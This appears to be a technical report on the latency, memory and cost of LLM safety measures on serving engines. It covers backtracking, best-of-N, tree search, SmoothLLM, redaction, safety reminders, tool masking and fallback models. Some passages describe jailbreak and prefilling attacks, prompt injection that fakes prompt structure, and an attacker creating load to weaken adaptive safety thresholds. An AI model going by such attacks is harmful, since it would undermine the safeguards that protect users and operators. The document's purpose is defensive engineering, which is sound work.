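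Leaving the discarded text in context also slows the next turn of a conversation. The engine computed the answer's keys and values with the discarded text before it, but the new prompt contains only the cleaned-up answer. The prefix cache therefore matches only the original prompt, and the engine has to process the old answer again. This takes only about 8 ms for 500 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model.

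Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to remove only the faulty part of a response. The model generates one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The KV cache stays unchanged, and software outside the model deletes the text from a small buffer before the user sees it. The buffer must be at least as long as the deletion. At 50 tokens a second, a 50-token buffer would delay every user's stream by one second.

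Across five Gemma and Llama models, the share of harmful queries that produced a harmful answer fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. In one test, blocking the deletion command raised that share from 1% to 18%, so the training alone explains only a small part of the improvement.

Sel and colleagues estimate that their command saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per correction on hosted models compared with BSAFE, the *Backtracking for Safety* method that repeats the harmful passage before replacing it. They counted about 73 saved tokens and converted them to time at typical serving speeds. Their result implies 21 to 29 tokens a second, and at 50 the saving would be about 1.5 seconds. No 2026 paper on resampling for safety appears to measure latency on a serving engine, so the 2024 vLLM test remains the best evidence.

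### Sixteen candidates in memory

Best-of-N discards the most text, and all its candidates need memory at the same time. Llama-3.1-8B stores 128 KiB of KV cache per token, so a single answer of 4,096 tokens takes up 0.5 GiB and 16 candidates of that length take up 8 GiB. On the 80 GB H100 from the earlier examples, 8 GiB is 13% of the memory left for the cache and could hold 32 ordinary requests of 2,048 tokens each.

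The candidates can share the cache for the prompt, but each needs its own cache for the text that differs. If 2,000 of the 4,096 tokens belong to a common prompt, the total falls to 4.3 GiB. If nearly all the tokens belong to the answers, sharing saves almost no memory.

The extra cache also slows down other users' requests, because the GPU has to read it in every decode step. When the candidates reach full length, reading the extra 8 GiB adds about 2.6 ms per step, which would raise the step time for a batch of 32 other requests from 7.3 ms to 9.9 ms.

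Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, write that N hardly affects latency, because the engine can generate all candidates in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, list three reasons why larger batches of candidates take longer on a shared server:

- If the server has no room for all the candidates at once, some have to wait.
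- The user has to wait for the longest candidate.
- The extra candidates can lengthen every decode step.

Waiting for the longest candidate can take considerable time even on an idle server. If lengths followed an exponential distribution, the longest of 16 answers would average 3.4 times the mean length. The number of candidates doesn't fully determine the load on the system. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) holds the number of candidates fixed and studies how the load changes with the number of generation calls and the batch size.

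Sun and colleagues reduced the work by stopping weak candidates early. Their method, Speculative Rejection, works as follows:

1. The engine starts far more candidates than could fit in memory at full length.
2. When memory is almost full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers.
3. The engine drops a fixed share of them, those with the lowest scores, and continues with the rest.
4. It repeats the scoring each time memory runs low and finally returns the best complete answer.

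This works because early scores partly predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 answers, an ideal cut-off after 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best answer. That cut-off is known only in hindsight, so in practice it has to be estimated.

Ordinary best-of-N could run at most 120 candidates at once on one 80 GB H100, so running 480 would have taken four times as long. With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, it needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one. Speculative Rejection's advantage was smaller with a chat-tuned Llama model, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to reject candidates.

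The baseline for Speculative Rejection used a standard Hugging Face function rather than a tuned serving engine, so part of the method's advantage may come from software. A larger problem for a public service is that the method deliberately fills the GPU's memory for one prompt, when other users' requests need that memory too. The reward models also scored general quality, not safety alone.

Jacobson and colleagues limit the number of candidates instead. Their method generates a small first batch and starts a second only if the best score is below a threshold. The threshold falls as the first batch takes longer, so a busy server generates fewer candidates. In simulations on general preference data, the method matched the reward of best-of-N with a lower combined total of generation and delay.

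Using such a threshold for safety would be risky because the service would accept less safe answers when it is busy, and an attacker could create the load. A fixed minimum safety score would prevent this, and the service could still use latency to decide how much effort to spend improving answers above that minimum.

### Ten samples or ten altered prompts

Ten samples from the same 2,000-token prompt need only one prefill, which takes about 32 ms for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. One copy of the prompt's KV cache takes up 0.26 GB.

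*SmoothLLM* (2023), an early defence against jailbreaks, loses this advantage. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes each one differently and combines the resulting answers, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes. Some attacks add a string of seemingly random characters to a prompt, and the string often stops working if a few characters change. Randomly inserting 10% more characters, or changing a continuous stretch of 10%, cut one such attack's success rate to below 1%.

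Prefix caching only reuses work up to the first changed token. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters at random, the first change usually comes within a few words, before the end of the first 16-token cache block. Prefilling ten copies then takes about 320 ms, because the server must process about 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Their prompt caches take up 2.6 GB instead of 0.26 GB. Misspelt words may also split into more tokens, which would increase both prefill time and memory use.

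Changing a single stretch of the prompt lets the engine reuse more of the cache. The stretch starts 45% of the way through the prompt on average, so the engine has to process about 12,600 tokens for ten copies if it reuses every shared prefix. It can also keep a system prompt in the cache if the defence leaves it unchanged. Either way, the service still has to decode ten answers, or enough of each to see whether the model refuses.

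### Searching a tree of partial answers

Tree search combines rollback with best-of-N. The engine extends an answer in several directions, scores the branches and returns to the promising ones.

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to generate short continuations and judge whether each one is harmful. After each search, it goes back to the end of the text kept so far. After several searches, it keeps the continuation it has visited most often and starts again from there. This raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%.

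RAIN took 3.8 to 4.4 times as long as ordinary decoding on models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared it with generating 500 complete answers and letting the model choose one. This took 500 times as long as ordinary decoding and raised the harmless share for LLaMA 30B to only 88%. It didn't improve the 7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the huge number of possible texts, but the small model's poor judgment probably contributed, because it identified harmful text correctly in only 52% of cases.

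The time comparison is biased in RAIN's favour. A serving engine could generate many of the 500 answers in one batch, which would take far less than 500 times as long as generating one. RAIN's searches have to run one after another, because each depends on the scores from the last.

Li and colleagues also state that RAIN needs no more memory than ordinary decoding. This holds for the weights, because RAIN uses no second model. But the engine must keep the KV cache of the branches it may return to or recompute it, and the paper doesn't measure the memory or computation this takes.

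Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Saffron-1* that tree search wastes much of its computation on scoring, because an ordinary reward model needs a separate call for every possible next token. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B to score all possible next tokens in one call, and used it to keep the N safest partial answers after every token.

Saffron-1 also avoids storing duplicate keys and values. It arranges the candidates in a trie, a tree in which each node is one token, and stores one copy of that token's cache entries for all the candidates that pass through the node. In the earlier example, 16 candidates that share the first half of their 4,096 tokens would need 4.25 GiB instead of 8 GiB. Candidates that differ from the first token would save no memory.

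Qiu and colleagues tested defences for Llama 3 8B against prefilling attacks. With the same computation for each defence, best-of-N cut attack success on one set of prompts from 90% to 58%, and Saffron-1 cut it to 41%. Earlier tree-search methods did worse than best-of-N, at 76% and 79%. Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to cut attack success to about 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190 trillion.

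The threefold saving in operations may reduce latency only slightly. On an H100, 190 trillion operations take about 190 ms and 60 trillion about 60 ms. But Saffron-1 has to run both models in turn for each token, and the answers had up to 32 tokens. Reading both models' weights 32 times takes at least 170 ms, so the minimum time for a request that runs alone falls by only about 10%, from about 190 ms to 170 ms. In a shared batch, other requests would use the same weight reads, so the saving in operations would matter more.

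The paper gives no latency figures, and its answers are too short to show the memory problem. Sixteen answers of 32 tokens need only 64 MiB of KV cache, even without sharing. Other search methods are likely to be even slower. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes Monte Carlo tree search as less practical for low-latency services because the search repeatedly generates trial continuations.

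### How often resampling triggers

Resampling adds little load if the service regenerates answers only after a flag and flags are rare, and in production they can be very rare. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production inputs, moderation blocked 0.11% to 0.15% of turns. Blocked harmless prompts made up 0.09% to 0.12% of all turns. Anthropic's latest classifiers would have refused 0.05% of requests in the test described earlier.

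Rates on benchmarks are much higher. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a small general-purpose model used as a guard wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless answers. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, one filter flagged 4.07% of answers to ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts, and another flagged 9.6% on a benchmark with many harmful prompts. Operators therefore have to measure the rate on their own traffic.

The next table shows how load and delay depend on that traffic. All answers have the same length. The service regenerates a wrongly flagged answer once and then accepts it. Hostile requests fail every check, and the service stops after five attempts. The percentiles cover all requests and are relative to a single attempt.

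| Harmless answers flagged | Hostile share of requests | Mean work | 95th-percentile delay | 99th-percentile delay | 99.9th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0% | 1.001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2% | 0% | 1.02 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6.9% | 0% | 1.07 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.12% | 2% | 1.08 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.42 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without hostile traffic, mean latency barely changes, but latency at a given percentile doubles once the false-alarm rate exceeds the share of requests above that percentile. At a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, latency doubles at the 99.9th percentile, but an operator who reports the 99th sees no change. The table's figures for harmless requests are optimistic, because a prompt on a sensitive topic may trigger the same false alarm again.

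Hostile requests matter more for capacity because each one can use every attempt. If they make up 10% of requests, the server can handle about 30% fewer requests. The high percentiles then mostly reflect attackers' delays, so the operator should report harmless requests separately. In the last row, the 99th-percentile delay is 2 for harmless requests, compared with 5 for all requests. On a full server, harmless requests would also have to queue.

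How often a model trained to backtrack resets also depends on traffic. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model almost never reset on ordinary prompts, but it reset 99% of answers under prefilling attacks and 37% to 85% under three other attacks. Xu and colleagues designed SafeSpec to roll back and draw extra samples only when it detects an unsafe segment, so the amount of work it does depends on traffic too.

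Refusing after a second flag would limit the load and the number of attempts an attacker gets. With at most two attempts, the mean work in the last row would fall from 1.42 to 1.12, and harmless users would still get the one retry the example assumes they need.

RAIN and best-of-16 add work to every request, even when few requests are harmful. RAIN takes about four times as long for harmless prompts too, and best-of-16 always generates 16 answers. A service could instead generate one answer and produce 16 new candidates only if a guard flags it. If the guard flagged 0.15% of requests, the server would generate only 2.4% more tokens on average. The 16 candidates could still take up 8 GiB of memory each time, so the server would need to keep some memory free or make flagged requests wait.

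## Rewriting prompts, answers and conversation history

Some safety methods change text that the model will process again. For example, a filter may remove a name from the conversation, an application may add a warning to the prompt, or a service may withdraw a tool. These edits need almost no computation, but prefix caching requires an exact match, so changing one token makes the stored keys and values for every later token unusable.

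The delay therefore depends mainly on where the edit falls, not on its size. The table gives the GPU time for edits to a 100,000-token conversation when the Llama-shaped 8-billion-parameter model runs on one H100.

| Edit | Tokens to process | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Append a 200-token note | 200 | 14 ms |
| Rewrite the newest answer of 500 tokens | 500 | 35 ms |
| Change a word at token 20,000 | 80,000 | 3.8 s |
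| Change the first word | 100,000 | 4.3 s |

These times include the arithmetic of attention, which the earlier examples left out. To process a token, attention needs about 0.5 million operations for each earlier token. At position 60,000, that is 31 billion operations, twice as many as the rest of the model performs for that token.

Rewriting the newest answer may not raise the customer's bill. In the multi-turn example in Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prompt caching*, each request reads the older conversation from the cache and writes the last answer and the new message to it. The customer pays for that write whether or not a filter has changed the answer.

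### Redacting text at token 20,000

Edits to old text matter most for agents, which add every tool call and its result to their history. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the agent Manus, reports about 50 tool calls per task and about 100 input tokens for every output token. Most of that input is old text that the cache can supply.

Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of history in the cache, and a filter then removes a customer's address at token 20,000. On the next turn, the server can reuse the first 20,000 tokens but must recompute the other 80,000. When Ji wrote in July 2025, cached input for Claude Sonnet cost a tenth as much as fresh input. At that ratio, the redaction multiplies the turn's input bill by about 8.

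The increase is now larger for many models, because providers have cut the price of cached input and charge extra for writing to the cache. The next table uses current prices from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. It covers only the 100,000 tokens of history and assumes the shortest available cache lifetime.

| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | Cache write, per million tokens | History unchanged | After the redaction | Increase |
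|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.020 | $0.804 | 40 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $10.00 | $0.040 | $0.808 | 20 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $0.020 | $0.404 | 20 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 | $0.625 | $0.005 | $0.051 | 10 times |

The cost of the whole turn rises by a smaller factor. If the turn also adds 1,000 new tokens and the model writes 500, the total for Claude Fable 5.2 rises about 17-fold, from 5 to 83 cents. The extra charge occurs only once, because the next turn can read the edited history from the cache. But a filter that changed something near token 20,000 on every turn would add about $39 over 50 turns of this length.

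The loss can also extend to text before the edit. Anthropic's system stores cache entries only at marked points called breakpoints, and checks at most 20 positions for earlier entries, counting back from a breakpoint. In a task with 50 tool calls, an edit a fifth of the way through could lie about 80 positions back. With a single breakpoint at the end, the system would find no match and reprocess all 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.00 instead of $0.80. A second breakpoint just before the redacted passage avoids this.

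Losing the cache delays users less than these prices suggest. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that, in about 2,300 test runs, caching a prompt brought the first token 7% sooner at 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner at 150,000 or more. Losing the whole cache at that length would make users wait about three times as long for the first token. That wait also includes queueing and other work that caching does not shorten.

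A redaction can also waste memory on a self-hosted server. The old entries for the last 80,000 tokens occupy 10.5 GB, a sixth of the H100's space for KV cache. No later request will match them, but the engine discards the least recently used blocks first, so it may discard entries that other users still need before it discards these.

Redacting personal data slows serving least when it happens before the text first enters the history, because the cache then never contains the original. The filter should also give the same result every time. If it replaced a name with a new random code on each turn, the history would keep changing. Ji describes a similar fault in software that writes the fields of a data record in a varying order.

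Late redactions are sometimes unavoidable, for example when a user asks for deletion. An operator can make several at once so the conversation loses its cache only once. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes the same approach for images. When a conversation in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approaches its image limit, the software removes a batch of the oldest images, which causes one slow turn per batch instead of one per new screenshot. Less urgent edits can wait until the software replaces the history with a summary or the cache expires. On Anthropic's service, a cache expires by default after five minutes without use.

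Removing an address from a prompt does not delete the keys and values already computed from it. OpenAI may keep them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours and offers no way to clear them manually. Anthropic holds them only in memory and deletes them soon after they expire.

### Safety reminders and random markers

A fixed safety reminder at the start of the prompt does not harm the cache, but a reminder that appears only when a classifier raises a flag can. If the application inserts this reminder into the system prompt, the whole conversation loses its cache. Removing the reminder later has the same effect, unless the entries from before the insertion still exist.

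Appending the reminder to the newest message avoids both losses. Claude Code does this when a file changes during a session or the user switches to a mode in which the model plans before editing. Since GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface has placed instructions for a single request after the conversation. The customer pays the full input price for these instructions each time, but a 200-token reminder to GPT-6.2 Astra costs only 0.16 cents. Inserting the same reminder at the front of a 100,000-token conversation would cost about a dollar.

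Placing the reminder late in the context may also make it more effective. Manus keeps rewriting its to-do list at the end of the context because Ji found that this helps the model keep track of its goals.

An appended reminder can still prevent cache hits if the application removes the reminder on the next turn. Anthropic's automatic caching places the breakpoint on the last block, which is the reminder. Every stored entry then includes a reminder that later requests lack, so none ever matches. The developer can avoid this by leaving old reminders in the history or by manually setting a breakpoint just before the reminder.

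Random prompt templates cause a similar problem. Prompt injection often works by imitating the structure of the prompt, for instance by faking the end of a quoted web page and then adding instructions. As a defence, an application can enclose untrusted text in a random marker that the attacker can't guess. But if the system prompt includes a new marker for every request, the server can't reuse cached computation for the text after it. In the earlier example with a 4,000-token system prompt, a marker near the start would add about 65 ms of prefill to every request.

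The application could choose from eight fixed templates instead. Their cached copies would take up 4.2 GB, leaving the server room for 456 requests instead of 484. But an attacker would guess the right template one time in eight, which is far too often if the attacker can try repeatedly.

It is better to keep the marker fully random and introduce it immediately before the untrusted text. In an agent's history, each tool result can have its own marker, as long as the application keeps that marker in later turns. Manus similarly varies the format of new actions and observations, but does so because Ji found that a very uniform history leads the model to repeat itself. Randomness does not harm the cache if the software applies it once, when it adds the text. This does not work for defences that alter several copies of the whole prompt, such as SmoothLLM.

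### Withdrawing a tool during a session

An operator may want to remove one of an agent's tools during a session, for example to block web access after the agent has read confidential files. Tool definitions normally come near the front of the prompt, and according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, changing one invalidates the cache for the tools, the system prompt and the entire conversation. Deleting the tool's definition, the obvious way to remove it, would therefore raise the cost of the next turn's input on Claude Fable 5.2 from $0.02 to $1.00 if the history is 100,000 tokens long.

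Ji recommends masking tools instead of removing them. The definitions stay in the prompt, and the engine sets the probability of certain tokens to zero so that the model can't choose a forbidden tool. Manus gives related tools names with the same prefix, such as "browser_" or "shell_". The application can write the start of a tool call, including the prefix, so that the model can only pick a tool from the permitted group.

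Masking also avoids confusing the model. Ji found that when the history refers to tools that the prompt no longer defines, the model may use the wrong format or call tools that don't exist. Under speculative decoding, an unmasked draft model may propose forbidden tools, but the engine would reject only the few tokens that name them.

Providers differ in how well they support restricting tools without losing the cache. OpenAI lets developers send the full list of tools with every request and separately specify which ones the model may call, which leaves the cached prefix intact. Changing Anthropic's "tool_choice" setting, which controls whether the model has to use a tool, keeps the cache for the tools and system prompt but loses it for the conversation. In a long session, this loses nearly as much of the cache as deleting a tool definition.

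In Claude Code, whether blocking a tool affects the cache depends on how the software loads tools. By default, it fetches most tool definitions only when the model searches for them, so blocking a tool leaves the prompt unchanged. If that search is unavailable, blocking a tool removes its definition from the prompt, and the cache is lost. Narrower rules, such as a ban on commands that delete files, never affect the cache, because the software checks them only when the model attempts a call. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends a message when the user changes which actions need approval.

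Checking each tool call before it runs is a stronger safeguard than masking. A mask controls only what the model writes through one particular engine, and the model may keep attempting to call a tool that the prompt still describes. Software that blocks forbidden calls works regardless of what the model writes, and it leaves the cache unchanged.

### Moving a flagged conversation to another model

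Some services pass suspicious requests to a different model. Like a guard model, the new model can't use the old one's KV cache, so it has to process the whole conversation.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes such a system. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can have the service automatically retry declined requests on another Claude model. In Claude Code, the session then continues on that model. Anthropic's own applications also switch models by default. If a user turns this off, the conversation pauses after a classifier flags a request.

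On most of Anthropic's models, writing text to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it, so switching models in a long conversation would normally be expensive. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that lowers the price of the retry to what it would have been if the conversation had been on the new model from the start. The refund doesn't cover requests that Claude Haiku 5.5 declines.

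The refund removes the charge, but the computation still takes time. Even the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need 4.3 seconds to read 100,000 tokens on one H100. If the classifier stops the first model before it produces any output, the user also waits for that attempt.

To avoid repeating this on every turn, the service records which model took over and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. After that, the conversation may go back to the original model, but that model's five-minute cache will usually have expired, so the switch back usually requires another full prefill.

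Such switches should have little effect on average load, because Anthropic's latest classifiers flag very few requests. The delay affects only a few users, mostly those with long conversations.

The fallback model also needs spare capacity. If it is overloaded, the service returns the original refusal, so a surge of flagged requests leads to more refusals rather than unchecked answers. This is safer than a monitor that skips its checks under load, but users whose requests the classifier wrongly flagged would get no answer.

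### Models with recurrent layers

The examples so far assume that the engine can keep the cache up to the edited token and discard the rest. This is easy with attention, which stores separate keys and values for each token. Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers like those in HaloGuard 2.0. These layers keep only a fixed-size state and overwrite it with each new token, so the engine can't recover the state after token 20,000 from the state after token 100,000.

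To reuse a prefix, the engine needs the attention layers' keys and values for every token in the prefix, and each recurrent layer's state saved exactly where the prefix ends. If the last saved state before the redaction were at the end of a 4,000-token system prompt, the engine would recompute 96,000 tokens instead of 80,000. Rolling back an answer by 20 tokens takes almost no computation in a model without recurrent layers, but here it also requires a suitable saved state.

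Saving recurrent states at short intervals takes a lot of memory. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Marconi* that saving one every 16 tokens would bring the cache for a 10,000-token text to 17.4 GB in a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters, 3.3 times as much as an ordinary model of the same size needs. In a test that saved a state every 32 tokens, later requests reused only 0.4% of the recurrent states, compared with 25% of the stored blocks of keys and values.

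Marconi, their caching system, saves states only where reuse seems likely:

1. Before processing a prompt, it compares the text with earlier requests. If the prompt shares an opening with one of them and then diverges, the system saves the state at that point, which often marks the end of a common system prompt.
2. It also saves the state after the last token of each answer, where the next turn will normally continue.
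3. When memory runs low, it considers how much computation each entry would save for the space it takes up, as well as how recently a request used it.

On average, Marconi found 4.5 to 34.4 times as many tokens in the cache as existing systems and reduced the 95th-percentile time to first token by 36% to 71%. The comparison somewhat favours Marconi. No engine supported prefix caching for hybrid models at the time, so Pan and colleagues had extended vLLM to save a state for every block, which quickly filled the cache.

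Marconi's rules suit conversations where text is only added at the end. A redaction in the middle of an old tool result creates a branch at a point where the system is unlikely to have saved a state, so the engine has to go back to an earlier saved state. An operator who expects such edits could save a state after every tool call. Based on the 17.4 GB figure, one saved state takes up at most about 28 MB, so 50 per conversation would need at most about 1.4 GB.

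### Varied prefixes also slow decode

Prompts with different openings can slow generation even when they are all already cached. If all requests in a batch share a long prefix, each decode step reads the same keys and values for every request at about the same time, so the GPU can serve many of those reads from its small, fast on-chip memory.

Rathi, Preeti and Vutukuru (2026), in *Requests of a FEATHER Must Flock Together*, measured this effect with Llama 3 8B and vLLM on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU. They ran 500 requests at once, each with a 10,000-token prefix that was already in the cache. When one request had a different prefix from the other 499, decode throughput fell by almost half. Throughput stayed about the same from 2 to 20 prefixes, then dropped again when the cached prefixes no longer fitted in memory.

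Rathi and colleagues attribute the first drop to poorer use of on-chip memory. vLLM may also contribute, because its faster attention routine, cascade attention, works only when the whole batch shares a prefix. A single request with a different prefix would rule it out.

The Feather scheduler groups requests with the same prefix and learns from measured throughput when a smaller, uniform batch is better than a larger, mixed one. In one test with eight prefixes and 800 requests, eight uniform batches of 100 achieved nearly twice the throughput of larger mixed batches, whereas batches of 25 were too small to use the GPU well. Overall, Feather raised throughput 2 to 10 times for shared prefixes of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

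Part of that gain comes from finding common prefixes faster. In one test, several existing methods took 29% to 52% as long to find them as the GPU took to run the model. When Rathi and colleagues told the scheduler which prefix each request used, throughput was 2.2 times that of vLLM's first-come, first-served order. An application that assigns one of a few safety templates to each request already has this information and could pass it to the scheduler.

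The nearly twofold loss is a worst case for a safety method. It applies to a server whose requests all begin with the same long text until the method introduces a second version. A public service that handles many customers and conversations already mixes prefixes, so a few more variants should hardly slow decoding until they fill the memory.

### Corrections without a full recomputation

An application can often append a correction instead of changing old text. If a tool returned a wrong figure at token 20,000, adding a 50-token note at the end costs 0.05 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, while editing the figure costs 80 cents. Ji advises leaving an agent's failed actions in its history because the model is then less likely to repeat them.

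The exception to that advice is text that is dangerous in itself, which the operator has to remove. A note telling the model to ignore an injected instruction leaves the instruction in the context, where it can still influence later steps. A note also leaves a password or an address where the model could repeat it.

Cutting off the end of the history requires less recomputation than editing the middle, because the shortened history still matches an existing cache entry. If a web page containing injected instructions arrived at token 95,000, the application can return to the turn before it. Claude Code has a command for this. The agent loses everything it did after that point, so this works well for removing recent text but would discard 80,000 tokens of work in the redaction example.

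Operators who run their own engine can also reuse the old keys and values for the unchanged text after the edit. The engine first adjusts the keys for any shift in position. It can then recompute the tokens that the edit affects most and keep the rest. If it recomputed 15% of the 80,000 tokens, it would process only 12,000. Anthropic and OpenAI require an exact match, so their customers can't do this.

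The result is only approximate, because the engine keeps entries computed from the text before the edit. How far accuracy falls depends on how strongly the later text relies on the edited passage, so an operator would have to measure the loss on the intended task. Accuracy fell greatly when Song and colleagues loaded the wrong adapter's entries, but that mismatch affected the whole cached text, so a small edit should usually reduce it less.

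Approximate reuse is particularly unsuitable for redaction. The model computed the later keys and values while the address at token 20,000 was still in the prompt, and attention may have carried parts of the address into them. The model might still recover some of it from the cache after redaction. Approximate reuse also weakens a safety instruction inserted at the front, because the model computed the reused entries without that instruction.

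## How baseline, server load and engineering change the measured penalty

The measured slowdown from a safety method depends on the system its developers compare it with. Suppose a probe adds a fixed 2 ms to every decode step. In the ordinary PyTorch code that Chen timed, Llama-3.1-8B took about 16 ms per step for one request, so the probe would slow it by 12%. In Yu and colleagues' vLLM test, the same model took 7 ms per step, so the probe would slow it by 29%.

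A test that doesn't use an optimisation can't measure the slowdown from breaking it. Researchers often run one request at a time in Hugging Face Transformers, usually with no shared prefix to reuse and no draft model. A method that forces every request to run alone would show no slowdown in that setup, but it would cut throughput 21-fold on the first section's server with 32 requests.

The choice of serving software can affect speed more than the safety method does. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that researchers should expect 10 to 100 times less throughput with standard PyTorch than with vLLM, and that timings reported without naming the software are misleading. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) lists confusing implementation with algorithm as a common error in this field. EasySteer's general mode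 lost 10% against its developers' baseline, but far more against vLLM's default settings. SafeSpec was 2.06 times as fast as plain decoding, but 4% slower than the same system without its safety check.

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) measured how much the implementation affects the penalty. Its system, LMSM, runs detectors inside vLLM and refuses a request if a detector's score crosses a threshold. The detectors include a set of probes and a transcoder, which converts activations into interpretable features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The test used Qwen3-4B on an H100, with 256-token answers and batches of 1, 32 and 128 requests.

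| How the server runs the detector | Throughput, with default vLLM as 100% |
|---|---|
| Either detector, inside the CUDA graph | At least 96.4% |
| Probes, through a Python hook | 35% to 49% |
| Transcoder, on the CPU, 128 requests | 22% |

Running detectors on the CPU also required the team to switch off prefix caching and three other default features of vLLM, which alone reduced plain vLLM's throughput by 15% to 19%. The probes reduced throughput by 0.5% to 2.1% compared with vLLM with the same features off, but an operator who had to give up those features to use the probes would lose about ten times as much.

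### IBM's survey of conference papers

One reason for testing in PyTorch is that many methods don't run on a standard inference engine. In July 2026, Ko and Chen presented a survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026. According to their slides, unmodified vLLM could support 12.23% of the methods, and IBM's own plug-in could support all of them.

IBM presented the survey in a talk promoting its plug-in, and the slides omit the names of the conferences and how IBM chose and classified the papers. According to the slides, stock vLLM lacks access to attention, individual attention heads and activations inside a layer. It can export the activations passed between layers, so the 12% are probably the methods that need only those. The 100% for IBM's plug-in suggests that the sample contained only methods that read or change a model's internals, which guard models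 and resampling don't need to do.

The survey also measures whether an engine can run a method, not how fast, and it includes methods unrelated to safety, such as an IBM example that ranks documents for a search. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how many safety methods slow a server down, but it makes it plausible that there was no production engine to measure against for most papers on model internals.

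The missing support seems to be a limitation of the software rather than of the methods. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods and found that eight access points in the model covered all of them.

### Speculative decoding on idle and busy servers

When a safety method prevents speculative decoding, the server loses whatever speedup it would have gained, and that speedup depends on how busy the server is. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, a study presented at the systems conference MLSys, criticise earlier tests for using research prototypes that lack CUDA graphs and for running only one request at a time. They tested vLLM on H100s with its default optimisations on, using four models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, six sets of prompts and five drafting methods.

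The table includes three of their results with EAGLE, a type of draft head, which proposed three tokens at a time. The last row comes from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a later version, EAGLE-3, on an agent that writes code. The percentages show how much throughput a server would lose if a safety method switched off speculative decoding.

| Model and task | Speed-up with one request | Speed-up in a larger batch | Loss with one request | Loss in the larger batch |
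|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.73 | 1.21 (128 requests) | 42% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 1.68 | 1.61 (32 requests) | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3-70B, chat | 1.96 | 1.72 (32 requests) | 49% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, coding agent | Over 2.5 | Below 1 (more than 32 requests) | Over 60% | None |

The gain from speculative decoding shrinks as the server handles more requests at once, because checking drafts needs spare arithmetic capacity. At best, an H100 can process about 295 tokens per pass before arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. With three drafted tokens, each request adds four tokens to a pass, so about 74 requests reach that limit. Liu and colleagues also tried drafting a tree of 21 alternative tokens, which reaches the limit at about 13 requests. With one request, the tree was slightly faster than a chain of three tokens. At 64 requests, the chain was still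 faster than plain decoding, but the tree was slower than plain decoding on every task.

The two studies disagree about where the gain ends. Rejected drafts can't fully explain the difference. The agent's text was hard to predict, and the target model rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's drafts, but the chain in Liu and colleagues' test had 58% of its drafts rejected on mathematics problems and never fell below the speed of plain decoding. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B gained more in large batches than in small ones, although the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less in large batches. With long contexts, reading the KV cache can keep memory bandwidth the bottleneck even in a large batch, leaving arithmetic capacity free. Because the point where the gain ends can vary with the model and context length, an operator can't take it from someone else's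 benchmark.

By contrast, losing batching reduces throughput more as server load rises. A server handling one request has no batch to lose. With 128 requests of 2,048 tokens each, the formula from the first section gives 41 times the throughput of a single request, so a method that made them all run alone would reduce throughput by nearly 98%. Losing speculative decoding on the same server might reduce it by 17% or not at all.

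Removing a separate draft model could free capacity, because the draft model needs its own KV cache. Liu and colleagues calculate that pairing Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model raises the memory per token from 144 to 256 KiB. If memory limits the number of requests, removing the draft model makes room for 78% more tokens. EAGLE adds only about 3% to the memory per token, so removing it would free little.

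Energy use also depends on load. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) found that speculative decoding cut energy use by up to 29% in batches of 16 or fewer, but raised it by about 26% in batches of 128.

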